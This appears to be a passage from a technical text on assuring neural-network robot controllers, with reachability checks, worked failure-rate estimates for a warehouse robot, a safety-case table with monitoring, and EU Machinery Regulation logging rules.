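If the local check returns only yes or no, the second factor is 0 for regions it proves safe and 1 for all others.

They tested this on a TD3 controller that docks an underwater robot, using 500 starting states based on data from a water tank. The method gave a more pessimistic result than simulating individual paths, because reachable sets overestimate where the robot can go. With the original version of POLAR, the sets grew so fast that almost every region appeared unsafe. The researchers attribute the controller's low reliability to a training reward that favoured speed over safety. They ran the physical robot only from starting points that had passed the check, so the experiment doesn't show whether the predicted failure rate was right.

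Suppose a warehouse robot has three tasks, and all starting regions within a task are equally likely.

| Task | Share of journeys | Regions not proved safe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving along an aisle | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Crossing a junction | 25% | 4% | 1.0% |
| Docking under a shelf | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |

The total is 2.7%. If the checks cover every region and the model is correct, the true failure rate is no higher than this. If the developer checks only a sample of regions, as Dong and colleagues did, the total is an estimate.

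The total depends heavily on the first column of percentages. If the warehouse changes its routine so that docking makes up 15% of journeys and aisle driving 60%, the total rises to 4.6%, even though the controller is the same. Sampling error in these percentages matters much less. If 50 of 1,000 logged journeys involve docking, the true share is probably between 3.7% and 6.5%. Adjusting the share of aisle driving to compensate gives a total between about 2.5% and 3.0%.

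A missing task can cause a larger error. Suppose 2% of journeys start beside a glass partition that nobody listed, and half of those fail. The overall failure rate is then about 3.6%, but the calculation still gives 2.7%. The average is also a poor guide to the risk for someone who works beside the docking shelves, where the failure rate is 20%. An assessor should therefore set a limit for each task as well as for the total, and recalculate when the robot's work changes.

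Because the method needs a full model of the surroundings, it suits a fixed docking station better than an aisle full of people.

### A safety argument for a slow warehouse robot

A safety argument, also called a safety case, breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For example, a robot carries crates at up to 0.6 m/s in a warehouse open only to trained staff. It steers with a TD3 planner and has a separate safety-rated scanner and brake circuit. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², it stops in 0.30 metres, within its 0.5-metre protective field. The overall claim is that the risk of serious injury in this warehouse is acceptably low.

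| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Monitored after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it hits a person standing in its path | Stopping tests at full speed and load on the smoothest floor | The scanner can detect the person, and the brakes do not weaken | Stopping distance, in a weekly test |
| No planner command can delay the stop | Circuit review, and tests with a program that always commands full speed | Nobody changes the field or the speed limit without a review | Versions of the safety software and its settings |
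| The planner rarely triggers the stop | 3,000 independent runs on new layouts without a protective stop, and supervised driving on site | The warehouse and its staff's movements resemble the tests | Protective stops and timeouts per kilometre |
| The routes have no hazards that the scanner misses | A site survey, film on glass, and barriers at edges and overhangs | Staff report changes to the building | Contacts with the bumper, and a monthly survey |
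| A person who walks into the robot is not seriously hurt | Measured contact forces at 0.6 m/s, and covers over the wheels | The robot cannot trap anyone against a wall or shelf | Every contact and reported near miss |
| The load stays on the robot | Braking, turning and power-loss tests with the tallest permitted load | Staff load the crates as instructed | Platform tilt and dropped crates |

The third claim needs evidence from the site because simulated results may not hold in the real world, as the VIA controller's collisions in the laboratory showed. A proof of the speed rule would add support, but it would apply only when the sensor readings are correct.

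The failure rates of the planner and the stop can be multiplied only if the two failures are independent. Suppose the planner drives at an obstacle once in 1,000 journeys, and the stop fails once in 10,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the robot hits something once in 10 million journeys, or about once in 170 years at 60,000 journeys a year.

But both systems use lasers. If 1% of the obstacles that the planner drives at are also invisible to the safety scanner, the rate is about once in 100,000 journeys, or about once every 20 months. Making the brake circuit ten times as reliable would barely change the rate. Putting film on the glass or adding a different kind of sensor would help far more, so the site survey that supports the fourth claim deserves as much attention as the tests of the network.

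Collisions should be too rare to give early warning that an assumption has failed, but protective stops are common enough to count. If a fleet normally has 20 stops a month and they occur independently, 32 or more in one month would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The operator can decide in advance to lower the speed limit and review the logs if stops reach 32 in a month. A sudden fall in stops also needs checking, because the scanner may be failing to detect something.

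The Machinery Regulation requires machines to log new versions of safety software and keep each record for five years. If a machine with self-evolving behaviour uses software for a safety function, it must also be able to record data on the safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. A planner with no safety function may fall outside both rules, but without a record of its version number, scans and commands, nobody could tell whether it caused an accident.

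Retraining the network removes most of the evidence for the third claim, so the developer has to repeat those tests. The stopping tests remain valid if the robot's weight, brakes, scanner and speed limit are the same. Legally, an update counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it raises the risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Replacing the network while leaving the stop function unchanged would probably not qualify. Raising the speed limit to 1.2 m/s might, because the robot would then need 0.96 metres to stop and its protective field is only 0.5 metres long.
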